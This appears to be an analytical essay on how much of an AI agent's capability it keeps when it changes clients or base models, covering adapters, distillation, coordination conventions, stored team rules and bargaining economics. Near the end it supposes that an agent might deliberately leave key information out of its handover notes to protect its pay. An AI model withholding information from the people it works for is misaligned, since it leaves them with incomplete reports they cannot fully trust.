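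The useful part is easy to separate if it is in a file. It is harder to separate in an adapter, which mixes habits and conventions in the same weights, and the agent may not be entitled to take rules that a whole team maintains. With notes, a company and a vendor could agree that the agent keeps the first two rows and deletes the rest. This would reveal few of the company's secrets, although Li and colleagues caution that removing details does not guarantee privacy. The agent would lose little that could help it elsewhere, and it would no longer have the conventions most likely to mislead it at the next client.

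## Skills added by fine-tuning

Anyone with permission can read and edit the invoice agent's notes or give them to another model. The adapter that its vendor trained on old invoices is much harder to edit or pass on. It consists of millions of numbers, none of which stands for a particular booking rule, and it works only with the base model it was trained on. A fine-tuned skill can therefore lose its value when the developer replaces the base model, even if the agent stays with the same client.

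### How an adapter works

A language model processes text in layers. At several points in each layer, it takes a row of numbers X, which represents the text so far, and multiplies it by a large grid of weights W. The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a second product, so that the result becomes

XW + XBA

Fine-tuning leaves W frozen and changes only B and A, which are much smaller. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B might then be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096, for a total of about 131,000 numbers. The product BA has the same shape as W but can express only a limited range of changes to it. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of this kind for phones. The adapter for a small base model with 1.7 billion weights has 17.4 million weights and takes up 35 megabytes.

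The result depends on the base model. Suppose a layer in the invoice agent receives X = (0, 1) when an invoice line is a fuel surcharge, and its two outputs are scores for booking the line as energy and as transport. The base model gives XW = (5, 3), so it would choose energy, but the company books fuel surcharges as transport. Fine-tuning finds a B and an A for which XBA = (0, 3). The total is now (5, 6), so the agent chooses transport.

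Then the developer updates the base model. If the new model represents a fuel surcharge as (1, 0), a B that responds only to the second number gives zero, so the correction disappears. If the new model still uses (0, 1) but its own scores are now (8, 3), the correction raises the total only to (8, 6). In both cases the agent goes back to choosing energy, even though the adapter hasn't changed.

A larger upgrade can remove the parts of the model that the adapter attaches to. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor Qwen3.5-2B has 24, and three quarters of those use a different design for a central part of the layer. Such changes are frequent. Chen and colleagues count at least three new versions of Apple's on-device model between mid-2025 and June 2026, and each adapter works with only one version, according to Apple's documentation.

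An adapter that still loads can be more troublesome than one that fails to load, because no error warns the user. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) found adapters in public collections that didn't match the expected version of the base model, and nothing flagged the mismatch. They recommend checking the version before combining adapters or measuring their effects.

### Specific to a model or to a counterparty

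An adapter can lose value when it is used with a different base model or a different counterparty. Every ordinary adapter is specific to its base model, but how specific it is to a counterparty depends on what it contains.

| What the adapter holds | Worth to another counterparty with the same base model | What it takes to rebuild on a new base model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | High at most hospitals | Medical texts and questions, many of them public |
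| One firm's house style | Low, unless the next firm writes in a similar way | Samples of the firm's writing |
| One user's preferences | Very low for any other user | The user's past choices |
| Use of one firm's internal tools | Low, apart from general skill with tools | The tools, and records of people using them |

A hospital's agent could move to another hospital and keep nearly all the value of its medical adapter if both run the same base model. If the second hospital uses another model, somebody has to retrain the adapter, but the data is fairly easy to find. The present counterparty usually holds the data for the other three adapters, so an agent that leaves can't rebuild them. It would rarely want to, since they'd be of little use elsewhere. The exception is when a user switches to another company's phone, because the user's preferences are as valuable as before. But they have to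 work with a new base model.

*Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes how Salesforce trained an open-weight model to use tools, first on public and synthetic data from many fields, then on the kinds of tasks its own software handles. The public data brought modest gains on public benchmarks, and the Salesforce data brought further gains on a benchmark of the company's own tool calls. Google specialized a version of Gemini further, for its own programmers. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that the proprietary training data came to about a trillion tokens (word fragments). No other company could assemble that dataset or would have much use for a model that had learned Google's internal tools.

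Some companies change the model's own weights instead of adding an adapter. *Wnuan* (2026) does this to teach a model one enterprise's policies, technical standards and operating procedures. An agent with an adapter can leave the client's knowledge behind by detaching the adapter file. The Wnuan model has no such file, so the company would have to let the agent take the company's policies with it or keep the whole model.

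Keeping a specialization can also make an agent worse at other work. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) fine-tuned models for customer support. A model specialized in writing chatbot replies scored 42.3 on that task. It scored 18.1 on answering questions and 14.4 on summarizing conversations, compared with 39.6 and 53.0 for models specialized in those tasks. Retraining a single model on three more tasks, one after another, cut its score on the original task from 99.5 to 25.9. If a vendor retrained an agent's full weights for each new client, the agent could lose earlier skills in the same way, whereas separate adapters would preserve them.

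### Moving behavior instead of weights

Chen and colleagues set out to preserve a user's preferences when a phone gets a new base model. Their main test was movie tagging. Each of 19 users had tagged between 92 and 251 films, choosing from 15 tags such as "dark comedy". The phone's vendor supplies an adapter trained on other people's tags, and further training on one user's tags turns it into a personal adapter. The personal models' output matched the user's own tag for 54% to 59% of films that were not in their training data.

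After an upgrade, the simplest option is to use the vendor's new adapter, which has learned nothing about the user. This lowered accuracy by 15.4 percentage points in the upgrade from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, and by 12.1 points from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B. Retraining on the user's old tags avoids the loss, but the phone may have deleted them for privacy.

Heirloom uses the old personal model as a teacher. The phone runs this model over descriptions of films from the user's history and records the probability it gives to each of the 15 tags. It then unloads the old model, loads the new one with the vendor's adapter, and trains that adapter to give the same probabilities. This method needs the film descriptions but not the user's tags, and it needs only one base model in memory at a time, which matters because the two larger models wouldn't fit on the phone together.

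The table shows how far accuracy changed from that of the old personal model, in percentage points.

| Change of base model | Vendor's adapter | Old adapter copied | Retrained on the user's tags | Trained on the old model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | −15.4 | Not possible | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | −12.1 | Not possible | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | −13.7 | Only in part | +0.1 | −0.3 |
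| Refresh of Qwen3-4B | −14.3 | −7.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

In the three upgrades to a new generation, training on the old model's outputs came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's tags. Because there were only 19 users, the true gap could be more than 3 points in two of those upgrades, but even that would be far smaller than the loss from starting over.

The last row concerns a refresh, which changes the model's weights but keeps its structure. The old adapter still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the model got 23% of its previously correct answers wrong. That figure was still 17% after retraining on the user's tags, compared with 13% for Heirloom. A user may notice these new errors more than a small change in average accuracy. However, because Heirloom copies the old model's behavior, it also preserves more of its mistakes.

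A control test shows that the benefit came from the personal adapter. When the old model with only the vendor's adapter served as the teacher, accuracy ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below the personal model's. Training on only the teacher's top choice, without the probabilities of its other choices, also lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

Attempts to reuse the old numbers directly did much worse. Chen and colleagues tried a published method for converting an adapter to a related model on the Phi upgrade. The new model was right 8.9% of the time with the converted adapter and 26.3% of the time with no adapter. They had to write the code themselves from the method's equations, so its inventors might have done better.

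On one recent phone, a transfer for the 4B upgrade took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery. Retraining on tags took about 10 minutes but requires keeping the tags. A phone that has kept neither tags nor film descriptions can use public descriptions. In the 4B upgrade, a two-hour run with public descriptions left the model about 3 points less accurate than one with the user's own. A run of nearly 15 hours halved that gap.

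Two other tasks gave broadly similar results. When predicting the star ratings of 100 users, Heirloom did slightly better than the old model if it had all of a user's past reviews, and 0.9 points worse if it had only 128. When writing headlines in a user's style, it kept most or all of the old model's advantage over the vendor's adapter, but retraining on the user's own headlines did better. A finished headline gives the new model less information than a full set of probabilities does.

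Fine-tuned behavior can therefore be transferred to a model that can't use the original weights, as long as somebody can still run the old model. If the invoice agent's next client uses another base model, the vendor could run the old agent on a few hundred sample invoices, record which accounts it chooses, and train a new adapter on the results. The vendor would have to do this before losing access to the old agent. The results with public film descriptions suggest that the samples needn't come from the old client, so an agent might take much of a client's booking practice with it without copying any invoices. A company that wants to keep its practice secret would have to restrict what its former agent can still be asked, as well as which files it takes.

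This option lasts only as long as the old model is available. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs after January 6. A vendor with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 can record its behavior until January 14, and afterwards only if OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity, which it says is sometimes possible. The original training examples may survive, but an agent that has changed clients may no longer have them.

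### Adding the weight difference to a new model

A vendor that has the weights of both base models can try something cheaper. Call the old base model m_s, its fine-tuned version m_s′, and the new base model m_t. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, compute

m_t + (m_s′ − m_s)

The part in brackets is what fine-tuning changed in the old model. Adding it to the new one requires no training data and almost no computation. Lin and colleagues took the changes that turn the base Llama 3.0 8B into a model that follows instructions and added them to the base Llama 3.1 8B.

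| Benchmark | New base model | With the old changes added | Meta's own fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

The changes from the older fine-tuning made the new model follow instructions as well as Meta's own version did, but they brought only about a third of the improvement in competition mathematics. Meta had improved its fine-tuning between the two versions, and the older changes don't include what the newer training added.

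The method also requires the two models to be closely related. Lin and colleagues tested this with five snapshots from the training of one model, OLMo 2 7B. The final snapshot scored 65.5% on school mathematics. Its score rose to 77.1% when they added the changes from fine-tuning the previous snapshot, slightly better than the 75.5% from fine-tuning the final snapshot directly. Adding the changes from a much earlier snapshot instead lowered the score to 17.3%, but further training raised that model's score to 78.7%. Old changes that are harmful by themselves can therefore still be a good starting point if the training data is available.

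For an adapter, the difference m_s′ − m_s is BA at each point where it attaches, so copying an adapter onto a refreshed model is the same as adding that difference to the model's weights. In the Qwen3-4B refresh, this preserved about half of the personal model's advantage over the vendor's adapter.

In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined when simple copying fails. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical papers, then product reviews, computer science papers and news, and after each stage tested an adapter made for the original model. The adapter always did worse than it had on the original model, but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after the last, even though the model had had the most extra training by then. Xu and colleagues suggest that news resembles the model's original training data. If so, how well an adapter works after an update depends on what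 the update teaches as well as how long it is.

Some of the damage seems to occur because the old adapter has too little weight relative to the base model's own changes. In another preliminary test, Xu and colleagues combined the two. Adding them without weights scored 35.6% at sorting documents into 20 topics. Giving the base model's changes a weight of 0.6 and the old adapter a weight of 1.9 raised the score to 77.2%, so the adapter still contained most of what the task required.

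ReLoRA automatically searches for good weights and then trains the adapter further. On one language task, it reached the target accuracy in 8 hours, while training a new adapter took 71. The updates were simulated on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and none changed the model's structure. The method needs the training data, so it would speed up retraining for a client that stays but wouldn't help an agent that had to leave the data behind.

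*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder problem of moving an adapter between families of models without any data. The method finds the main directions in which each model's weights vary, aligns them, and translates the adapter from one set to the other. The paper reports that translated adapters improved accuracy by 0.85% on average, compared with 0.98% for adapters trained directly, but the individual results it lists average about 0.7% and 1.3%. Either way, direct training added little that could be transferred. On the test where direct training helped most, it raised Llama's accuracy by 7.7%, while the translated adapter raised it by 0.2%. On another test, the gains were 3.6% and 3.3%. The method may work for some skills, but it hasn't been shown to move a valuable specialization reliably.

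### Whether general models catch up

An agent loses nothing by leaving an adapter behind if a newer general model does just as well without it. In a small test of this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 separately for Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, and compared the results with the standard Llama 3.1. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 scored 33.0% against the fine-tuned model's 29.0%, and adding the changes from fine-tuning to Llama 3.1 didn't help. In Turkish, Llama 3.1 scored only 27.7% against 43.2%, and adding the changes brought it level with the fine-tuned model. Adding them also helped in Malagasy.

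Comparisons in medicine and science often favor general models. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every specialized medical model. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on photographs of wounds, and ChatGPT and Claude did better than the medical models. On the experimental science questions of *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for four science models.

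The general models were often much larger or newer, so those gaps don't show that specialized training is useless. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* makes this point about its own results, in which most medical models did no better than several general ones. Comparing a specialist with a general model of the same family is more informative, but there too the results are sometimes poor. Neither version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, beat the ordinary Gemma 3 on the wound photographs. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B did worse with medical jargon than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it.

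Fine-tuned models do better than general models on narrow tasks with a fixed form of answer. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), fine-tuned models with fewer than a billion weights scored 0.88 on a standard test of identifying how two things in a sentence are related, such as cause and effect. Leading general models scored 0.70 without any training for the task. Sorting invoice lines into accounts is a similar task. But the result can depend on which general model is used for comparison. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a small fine-tuned model scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts, just above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 and below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846.

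Specialized models also do better in some medical evaluations. In *MEDSYN* (2026), medical models averaged 64.1% on heart and lung cases, compared with 60.0% for the leading commercial models and 46.2% for general open models about ten times their size. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians who compared answers without knowing their source preferred OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. An earlier study had found the opposite. The newer study attributes OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customization, which can include much besides fine-tuning, so the lead is weak evidence about adapters in particular.

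*MedMeta* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. It tested how well MedGemma and Gemma draw conclusions from groups of medical studies. MedGemma did better when the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when both were given the relevant studies to read. Medical fine-tuning seems mainly to help a model recall facts, so an agent that can look those facts up needs it less.

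Specialist models may stay in use because they cost less to run, even where general models perform as well. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the smallest version of MedGemma cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. A hospital that reads thousands of scans a day might keep the specialist model for that reason alone. An agent that had to leave such an adapter behind might do equally good work with a large general model but earn less because that model costs more to run.

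Specialized models also tend to fall behind because each starts from a particular base model. Google compared its customized Gemini with the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini 3 already existed, because its internal test data was most complete for the older version. Salesforce's model completed 87% of tasks on a test of customer-management work, up from 79% before its training. GPT-4.1 completed 82%, but OpenAI is about to retire that model.

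General models have much more trouble catching up on what only one counterparty knows. Without the personal adapter, each newer base model in *Heirloom* was still at least 12 points worse at tagging films the way the user would. A model can't learn from public training data that one person files a certain kind of film under "dark comedy". Including eight of the user's tagged films with each request helped, but the new model still scored 6 to 15 points below the old personal model. Chen and colleagues note that larger models have sometimes done better with such examples than with fine-tuning.

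House style is probably easier to put into words. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, so fewer uses require fine-tuning. OpenAI may have had other reasons for closing the service, and Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells software for managing agents' instructions. But if a page of rules now works as well as an adapter, a firm can keep its style in a text file that many models can read. The file would then keep most of its value when the firm changed base models, though the style would be no more useful to another firm than before.

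## Shared routines and what the organization keeps

Some capability exists only between particular parties. If an invoice agent and a plant manager have agreed that "park it" means "pay it next month", the phrase saves them time, but neither can use it with anyone else. Teams also have routines, such as who reviews whose work, that no member could use alone. An agent that leaves can lose both the shorthand and the routines, while its old organization may keep the routines and pass them on to a replacement.

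### Conventions that only one partner understands

Researchers have studied such conventions with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to build five stacks, one per color, in numerical order, and can score at most 25 points. A player can use a hint to point out all the cards of one color or one number in a partner's hand. Hints are scarce and three mistakes end the game, so good teams give each hint more meaning than it literally has.

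An agent's self-play score is what it achieves with the partner it trained with, and its cross-play score is what it achieves with an agent from a separate training run. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods, all built on SAD, which was then a leading method for Hanabi.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
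|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained with plain SAD played almost perfectly with their own partners but very badly with agents trained separately on the same game by the same method. One agent used a hint about the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", while another took that hint to mean "play your second card". Either meaning works if both partners use it, but training settled on one by chance, so the signal was useless with a partner whose training had settled on another.

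Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point, or 0.9 if it is one particular lever. Partners who train together learn to pull one of the nine better levers. Strangers can't tell those nine apart, so choosing among them at random scores 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. They do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out. Other-Play applies this idea to Hanabi by shuffling the names of the colors separately for each agent during training. A convention that depends on one particular color then stops working, and the agents have to find signals that a stranger could also follow.

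Doing without conventions can lower scores with familiar partners. In the three-player game, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compared Other-Play agents with agents that used no conventions. The Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with familiar partners and 17.36 with strangers, while the others scored 20.52 and 20.41. Changing partners therefore lowered the score by 6.6 points with conventions and 0.1 without. As with Lazear's specialized workers, the better choice depends on how likely the relationship is to last. On these figures, conventions give the higher average score if the chance of keeping the same partners is above about 0.47.

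### Language models with unfamiliar partners

The Hanabi agents of 2020 had learned nothing except Hanabi. Language models have all learned from much the same human writing, which gives them many shared conventions before they play together. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had teams of language models play Hanabi. Teams of o4-mini scored 11.3 on average and teams of Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9. Replacing one player on an o4-mini team with Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points, with no sign of the collapse seen in 2020. This was a preliminary test of a single pair of models, both now old. Their scores also had less room to fall, since they were far below what the specialized agents achieved with familiar partners.

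Specialized agents can also become compatible if their developers agree on a training method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 11 working versions of Other-Play for another cooperative card game, Yokai. Agents scored 4.85 when paired across versions and 4.89 when paired within the same version, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Code from separate companies would probably differ more than these versions did.

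Two agents with the same weights can still follow different conventions. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a maze in which each could see only about half the squares, and they had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row and then column, and the second read them as column and then row. The mistake wasn't obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same either way.

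The remedy was a single opening message from a stronger model, o3, that spelled out the coordinate system. It greatly improved the results of two weaker models. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini also did better together when o3 wrote first, scoring 0.77 rather than 0.62 on a scale where 1 is a complete solution. A convention that fits in one message adds little to the loss from leaving, provided somebody thinks to send the message. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains agents to work out the convention when nobody explains it, by probing what a new partner can follow and steering it toward the best option.

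Two experiments with GPT-5 tested whether language models build up anything with a particular partner. In both, one player described abstract shapes so that the other could pick them out. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56% to 99% correct by the fourth time through the shapes. Human pairs improved from 81% to 93% and cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6, but GPT-5's stayed at nearly 60.

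Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested how much of the shared wording came from the partnership by comparing descriptions of the same shape from two GPT-5 agents that had never played together. Their wording overlapped about as much as that of real partners. Among people, strangers' wording overlapped clearly less than partners' did. GPT-5 may need practice to find descriptions that work, but different pairs probably end up with much the same ones. If so, an agent that left one GPT-5 partner for another would lose almost nothing. Moving to a human partner would be harder, since mixed pairs in the experiment by Jones and colleagues were still right only about 70% of the time at the end.

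Ordinary language models have little incentive to develop a private shorthand, because they aren't penalized for long messages. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that none of the unmodified models it tested became more concise with practice. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) rewarded a model for short messages as well as for success. By the fourth mention of a photograph, people responded 52% faster to the model's descriptions. Rewarding success alone made the messages 7% longer. A company that pays for every word its agents exchange might therefore save money by training them to be brief, but this might also make each agent harder to replace.

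### Rules that outlast a team

A routine can survive the departure of everyone who created it if the organization stores it. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for teams of eight software agents. When the same kind of problem recurs, a member proposes a rule. The system checks that the proposal rests on visible evidence and that the software could carry it out, and other members approve or oppose it. The software then applies an adopted rule to whoever holds the relevant role until the team revises or retires it.

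In one run, team members repeatedly changed a shared interface (the part of a program that other parts rely on) and broke each other's work. At step 12, they proposed a rule that anyone approving such a change must first check it against the written specification and a current test. The rule took effect at step 21, and the team amended it at steps 33 and 59. A comparison team without the system accepted 168 local changes but merged only two bundles into the finished product, while the team with it accepted 118 and merged 76.

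Du and colleagues then tested whether such rules help agents that had no part in making them. They gave a fresh team a new project and cleared the members' private memories, workspaces, message records, commitments and accumulated experience. No code from the earlier work carried over, and the organization kept only six rules and a list of which role each applied to. The rules required, for example, a current test result and an independent review before a merge. One group of teams inherited nothing, a second could read the rules, and a third could read them and used software that enforced them.

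| What the fresh team inherited | Behavioral tests passed | Tokens used per run |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% | 2.38 million |
| Rules as text | 34.6% | 2.62 million |
| Rules built into the software | 41.2% | 2.45 million |

Each figure covers 30 runs on ten products, all with GPT-5.6 Terra. The advantage of enforced rules over no rules is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.2 to 31.8 percentage points. The further gain from enforcing rules that the team could already read is less certain, with an interval of 0.7 to 15.6 points. But a separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 also suggests that enforcement helps. When teams made their own rules and the software didn't enforce them, the share of requirements they fully met fell from 22.2% to 15.0%.

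Developing rules takes far more tokens than inheriting them. In the main study, letting teams develop rules raised average use from 4.3 to 7.3 million tokens per run. Fresh teams that inherited the enforced rules got the benefit with almost no extra tokens.

The test conditions were more favorable than those of an ordinary handover. Du and colleagues picked the rules from types that had recurred across earlier runs and rewrote them so that software could enforce them. They also used the same ten products as in the main study, so some rules may have been tested on the products they came from. The rules are sound practice for almost any software team, so an agent that left without them would lose something useful elsewhere. That loss would come from parts left behind rather than from poor fit.

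### When the agent leaves and its knowledge stays

In Becker's account, a worker with specific training who leaves takes the skill with them, so the firm loses output and has to train somebody else. An organization that stores an AI agent's memory and routines can give them to a new copy of the agent the same day.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much this helps. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in its work and had a successor finish the job. Some successors got only the files the first agent left, while others also got a full log or a set of notes. Across three successor models, notes reduced the number of steps the typical successor needed by 20% to 46%, and the log reduced it by 57% to 59%. The share of tasks solved rose less, by 1 to 15 percentage points, and some of the smaller gains could be chance. So an organization that keeps a record mostly saves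 its next agent the effort of finding things out again.

The earlier example with the invoice agent shows who bears the loss. The agent's work was worth 100 a day to its company and 55 a day elsewhere with what it could take. Its knowledge of the company's approvers and habits accounted for 30 of the 100, so a newcomer with the same general reasoning and the company's credit ratings would produce 70. With the old agent's notes as well, the newcomer might produce 95, if the last 5 depends on things nobody wrote down.

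| | Old agent's output falls from 100 to | Company's output falls from 100 to |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer starts without notes | 55 | 70 |
| Newcomer gets the old agent's notes | 55 | 95 |

Keeping the notes reduces the company's loss from 30 a day to 5 but leaves the agent's at 45. If the handover were perfect, the whole loss would fall on the agent. That loss matters to the agent only if it has earnings or goals of its own.

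Companies can also keep people's knowledge in this way. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models firms whose AI tools gradually take over the expertise of senior staff. It estimates that workers in a reference team had paid 93% of the cost of building the capability that the tool now replaces. In Becker's model, workers who pay for their training earn the return on it, but here the firm gets a copy of the capability for the price of a software subscription.

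### Knowledge that the organization fails to keep

The retained copy is only as complete as the record, and a successor has to find anything missing in another record or learn it again. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots and wrote down what it learned after each practice attempt. With these lessons, its success rate on new scenes rose from 46.7% to 81.7%. Weaker models also did better when they read the same lessons, so good notes can help a successor that runs on a different model.

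An agent leaves a fuller record of its work than a person does, because its software can log every command. In *Handoff Debt*, successors given the full log needed fewer steps than those given notes, but their typical opening prompt was 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 with notes. The record mattered most when the first agent had seen a test fail and started to fix the problem. The files contained the half-finished fix but didn't show what had failed or what the agent had already tried. Even a full log may not show why an agent chose one approach over another, so some of what it knew can be lost when it leaves.

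Stored routines also go out of date. If a tenth of a company's rules stopped being correct each month and nobody replaced them, about half would still be correct after six months and just over a quarter after a year. In Catrinescu's model, knowledge specific to one firm, such as its old systems or the reasons for a past decision, enters the tool only through the firm's senior staff and loses value as the firm's tasks change. A firm that stops training juniors on difficult work eventually has too few people who could rebuild that knowledge. In the main simulation, output is only 1.5% lower by 2035, but the firm's capacity for work the tool can't do is 41% lower. Catrinescu has no measured rate for how quickly tools absorb expertise, so the dates are much less reliable than the mechanism.

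The danger seems smaller when one AI agent replaces another. Catrinescu's firm loses the people who could learn its business again, but a company that changes agents can still hire one that learns as well as the last. The new agent still needs time, access to the right people, and permission to change the rules. In the transfer test by Du and colleagues, the new teams could not revise what they inherited, so the results don't show how long the benefit would last in a changing business.

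A departing agent may keep a copy too, if its contract allows. The company's output doesn't change, because its own copy still works. The approvers' names are useless to the agent elsewhere, but rules like the six in Relic could make it more productive at its next client. If that client competes with the company, the agent's copy may hurt the company. A company with good routines therefore has a reason to restrict copying besides making the agent stay.

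### What a replaceable agent can claim

Copying also changes what the old agent can bargain for while it stays. Suppose it keeps its own earnings and could earn 55 a day elsewhere, and the organization would have to replace it with a newcomer who also costs 55. Suppose also that the two sides split equally the surplus from staying together, which is what they produce jointly minus what each could get without the other.

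| Per day | Newcomer without notes | Newcomer with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's output | 70 | 95 |
| Company's gain from hiring the newcomer at 55 | 15 | 40 |
| Surplus from keeping the old agent | 100 − 55 − 15 = 30 | 100 − 55 − 40 = 5 |
| Old agent's pay | 70 | 57.5 |
| Old agent's own loss from leaving | 15 | 2.5 |

The old agent and the newcomer cost the same, so the surplus equals the old agent's lead over the newcomer. Handing over the notes cuts that lead from 30 to 5 and shrinks the agent's premium too. An agent that would lose only 2.5 a day in pay by leaving has little reason to behave well. For today's agents, the same calculation applies to the vendor's fee, so a company that can give its notes to a rival vendor's agent has a good argument for a discount.

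A contract that fixed the agent's pay at 70 would keep its loss at 15. But once the company has the notes, it makes 30 a day with the old agent and could make 40 with a newcomer, so it would be tempted to replace even an agent that had behaved well. An agent that expects this has less to gain from behaving well, so the contract would also have to make dismissal without cause expensive.

An agent in this position could protect a premium of up to 15 a day by leaving out of its notes whatever a newcomer would find most useful. Song and colleagues found that professionals were less willing to release their knowledge to AI systems, which suggests that people sometimes make a similar calculation. None of the experiments here gave agents a reason to hold anything back, so they don't show whether agents would. A company worried about this could rely on automatic logs and rules built into its software,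 which depend less on the agent's willingness to share, or pay separately for good notes.

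## Whether an agent's reasoning ability is inherently portable

A company can keep a departing agent's notes and routines, but it seems to have no way of keeping the intelligence that wrote them. This suggests an argument that leaving never costs a capable agent very much:

1. The ability to reason and learn is useful to almost any counterparty.
2. It is the agent's most valuable asset.
3. Nobody can separate it from the agent.
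4. So the agent's most valuable asset always leaves with it.
5. So withholding its other assets cannot make leaving costly.

If this were right, the threat of ending a relationship would do little to keep an agent honest, however much the agent knew about its client. The argument works fairly well for human experts, except for its last step. An AI agent doesn't always take its reasoning ability with it when it leaves, because somebody else often controls that ability. The last step would be a mistake even if the ability always left with the agent.

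### Why the argument is attractive

An agent that reasons badly can't make much use of its other assets. In the workplace tests by Huang and colleagues, one small model gained almost nothing from having a memory because it recorded so few of the facts it needed. No set of notes will make a weak model strong. A strong model that has lost its notes can write new ones, so an agent that left with only its reasoning could learn the next client's business the way it learned the last one's. Its losses would be temporary, and they might be too small to matter if it learned fast enough.

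The claim that nobody can separate the ability from its bearer is also well founded for human workers. A machinist keeps the skill even after an employer takes back the tools and cancels the machinist's login.

Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on three families of models, although the products did very different jobs, so the models' ability is very general and can be useful elsewhere. But employers want more than general ability. In November 2026, Kelly Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of them met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. This is a reason to doubt that general ability is sufficient, but it doesn't show that the ability isn't general, because a model that falls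 short of that standard can still be worth renting for thousands of clients.

It is less certain that agents can learn on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces a test of whether models get better at a hard task, in this case a complex board game, by attempting it, and the results suggest that they struggle. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested did learn from experience, but mostly by recording facts, such as where a workplace stores its orders. Getting good at a difficult game probably takes more than that. The board-game results cover a single game and date from July 2026, so newer models may do better. For now, it is safer to assume that a departing agent can quickly learn new names and conventions than that it can quickly rebuild a difficult skill.

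### A machinist's skill and a rented model

According to Becker, a firm that develops a new process can't stop competitors from using it unless it has a patent or keeps the process secret. A worker's skills need no such protection, because nobody can use them without the worker's permission. Becker therefore calls the property rights in skills "automatically vested".

An AI agent is often in the opposite position. After the invoice agent leaves, its old client can get the same reasoning ability by starting a new session with the same base model, without asking the agent. The agent can use that ability only while the developer keeps renting it out. A closed model's weights resemble Becker's secret process more than the machinist's skill, because the developer's control over them depends on secrecy and contracts. An agent that relied on an unauthorized copy of the weights would have no secure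 right to it.

Hart and Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, worked out what Becker's premise means for lending. An entrepreneur needs an investor's money for a profitable project that requires both physical assets, such as machines, and the entrepreneur's skill. If the entrepreneur stops paying, the investor can seize the machines. Nobody can seize the skill, so the entrepreneur can't make a binding promise to keep supplying it. Economists call human capital inalienable for this reason.

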